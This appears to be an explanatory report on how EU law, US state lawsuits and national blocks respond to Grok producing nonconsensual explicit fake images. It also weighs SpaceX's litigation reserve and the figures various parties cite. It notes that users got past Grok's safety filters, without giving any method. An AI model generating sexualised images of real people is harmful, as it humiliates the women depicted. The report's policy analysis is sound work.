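The first rule is aimed at nudify apps. The second matters more for Grok, which is a general assistant. It also makes the EU's ban less strict than Minnesota's, because a company with reasonable safeguards doesn't break the rule just because a user gets past them.

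The word "reasonable" will probably cause arguments, because a measure can be reasonable and still fail quite often. In March, the European Parliament had wanted to exempt only systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. xAI can point to the filters it added in January, but a regulator could respond that journalists found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok's site in June. To settle the matter, a regulator would need to know how often the filters fail, and xAI could not tell Canada's commissioner that for its app and website.

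The highest fine for breaking the EU's ban on AI nudifiers is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. National authorities can also take an unsafe system off the market, Euronews (2026) reported. But before the ban became law, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully worked out who would enforce it.

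Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it hasn't enforced the ones it has. The question is fair for X, because the Digital Services Act already applied to Grok's public pictures. But the Act's duty to assess risks covers only very large platforms, while the new ban also covers small nudify apps and Grok's own app, where people make pictures that never appear on X.

The AI Act's labelling rules are less useful here. According to Ahmed, companies have had to mark realistic AI images as artificial since August, with extra time for existing systems. A label may stop a fake video from fooling voters, but a labelled picture of a woman whom Grok has undressed still humiliates her.

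The Riverfront Times reported that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. They acted without waiting for new laws. A block takes effect immediately and doesn't require proof of what a company knew. But it also cuts off people who use Grok for ordinary things, and it doesn't stop users elsewhere from making pictures of people in those countries.

### SpaceX's $530 million reserve

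Minnesota told the court in a brief that SpaceX had reserved "over half a billion dollars" for the Californian, Arkansan and British cases "and other claims". This supports the $530 million that the Riverfront Times reported, but not its claim that SpaceX set the money aside "specifically" for litigation over Grok's images. Some of it may be for disputes that have nothing to do with images.

A reserve is a company's own estimate of what it may lose, so it isn't an admission of guilt or a cap on what SpaceX could have to pay. At $150,000 each, about 3,500 successful claims under Masha's Law would use up the whole $530 million. Ahmed says the class action over training data covers thousands of victims.

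### Has any authority relied on Resemble AI's figures?

No court or regulator is known to have relied on Resemble AI's figures. Many of the cases began before the August report. Minnesota filed its brief two days after it and used CCDH's estimate of three million images, which an anti-violence group had given to legislators in March. Oregon sued in November, but its complaint instead cites tests of Grok and reports to NCMEC.

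The 87% figure would be of little use in court. A court has to decide what Grok did and whether xAI is responsible, and Grok's share compared with other tools doesn't help answer either question. If most of the 87% comes from CCDH's estimate, a lawyer would do better to cite CCDH directly. The $2.24 billion estimate of civil liability is no more useful, because judges and juries decide damages from evidence about particular victims.

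The figures that authorities do use have problems too. CCDH's count of three million images began several days after Grok's editing tool first became available, but Minnesota's attorney general stated in September that Grok made them in the tool's first 11 days. The state's brief also cites more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC, up to June 2025, of child abuse images "created with generative AI", although most of those reports came from Amazon and were about its training data.
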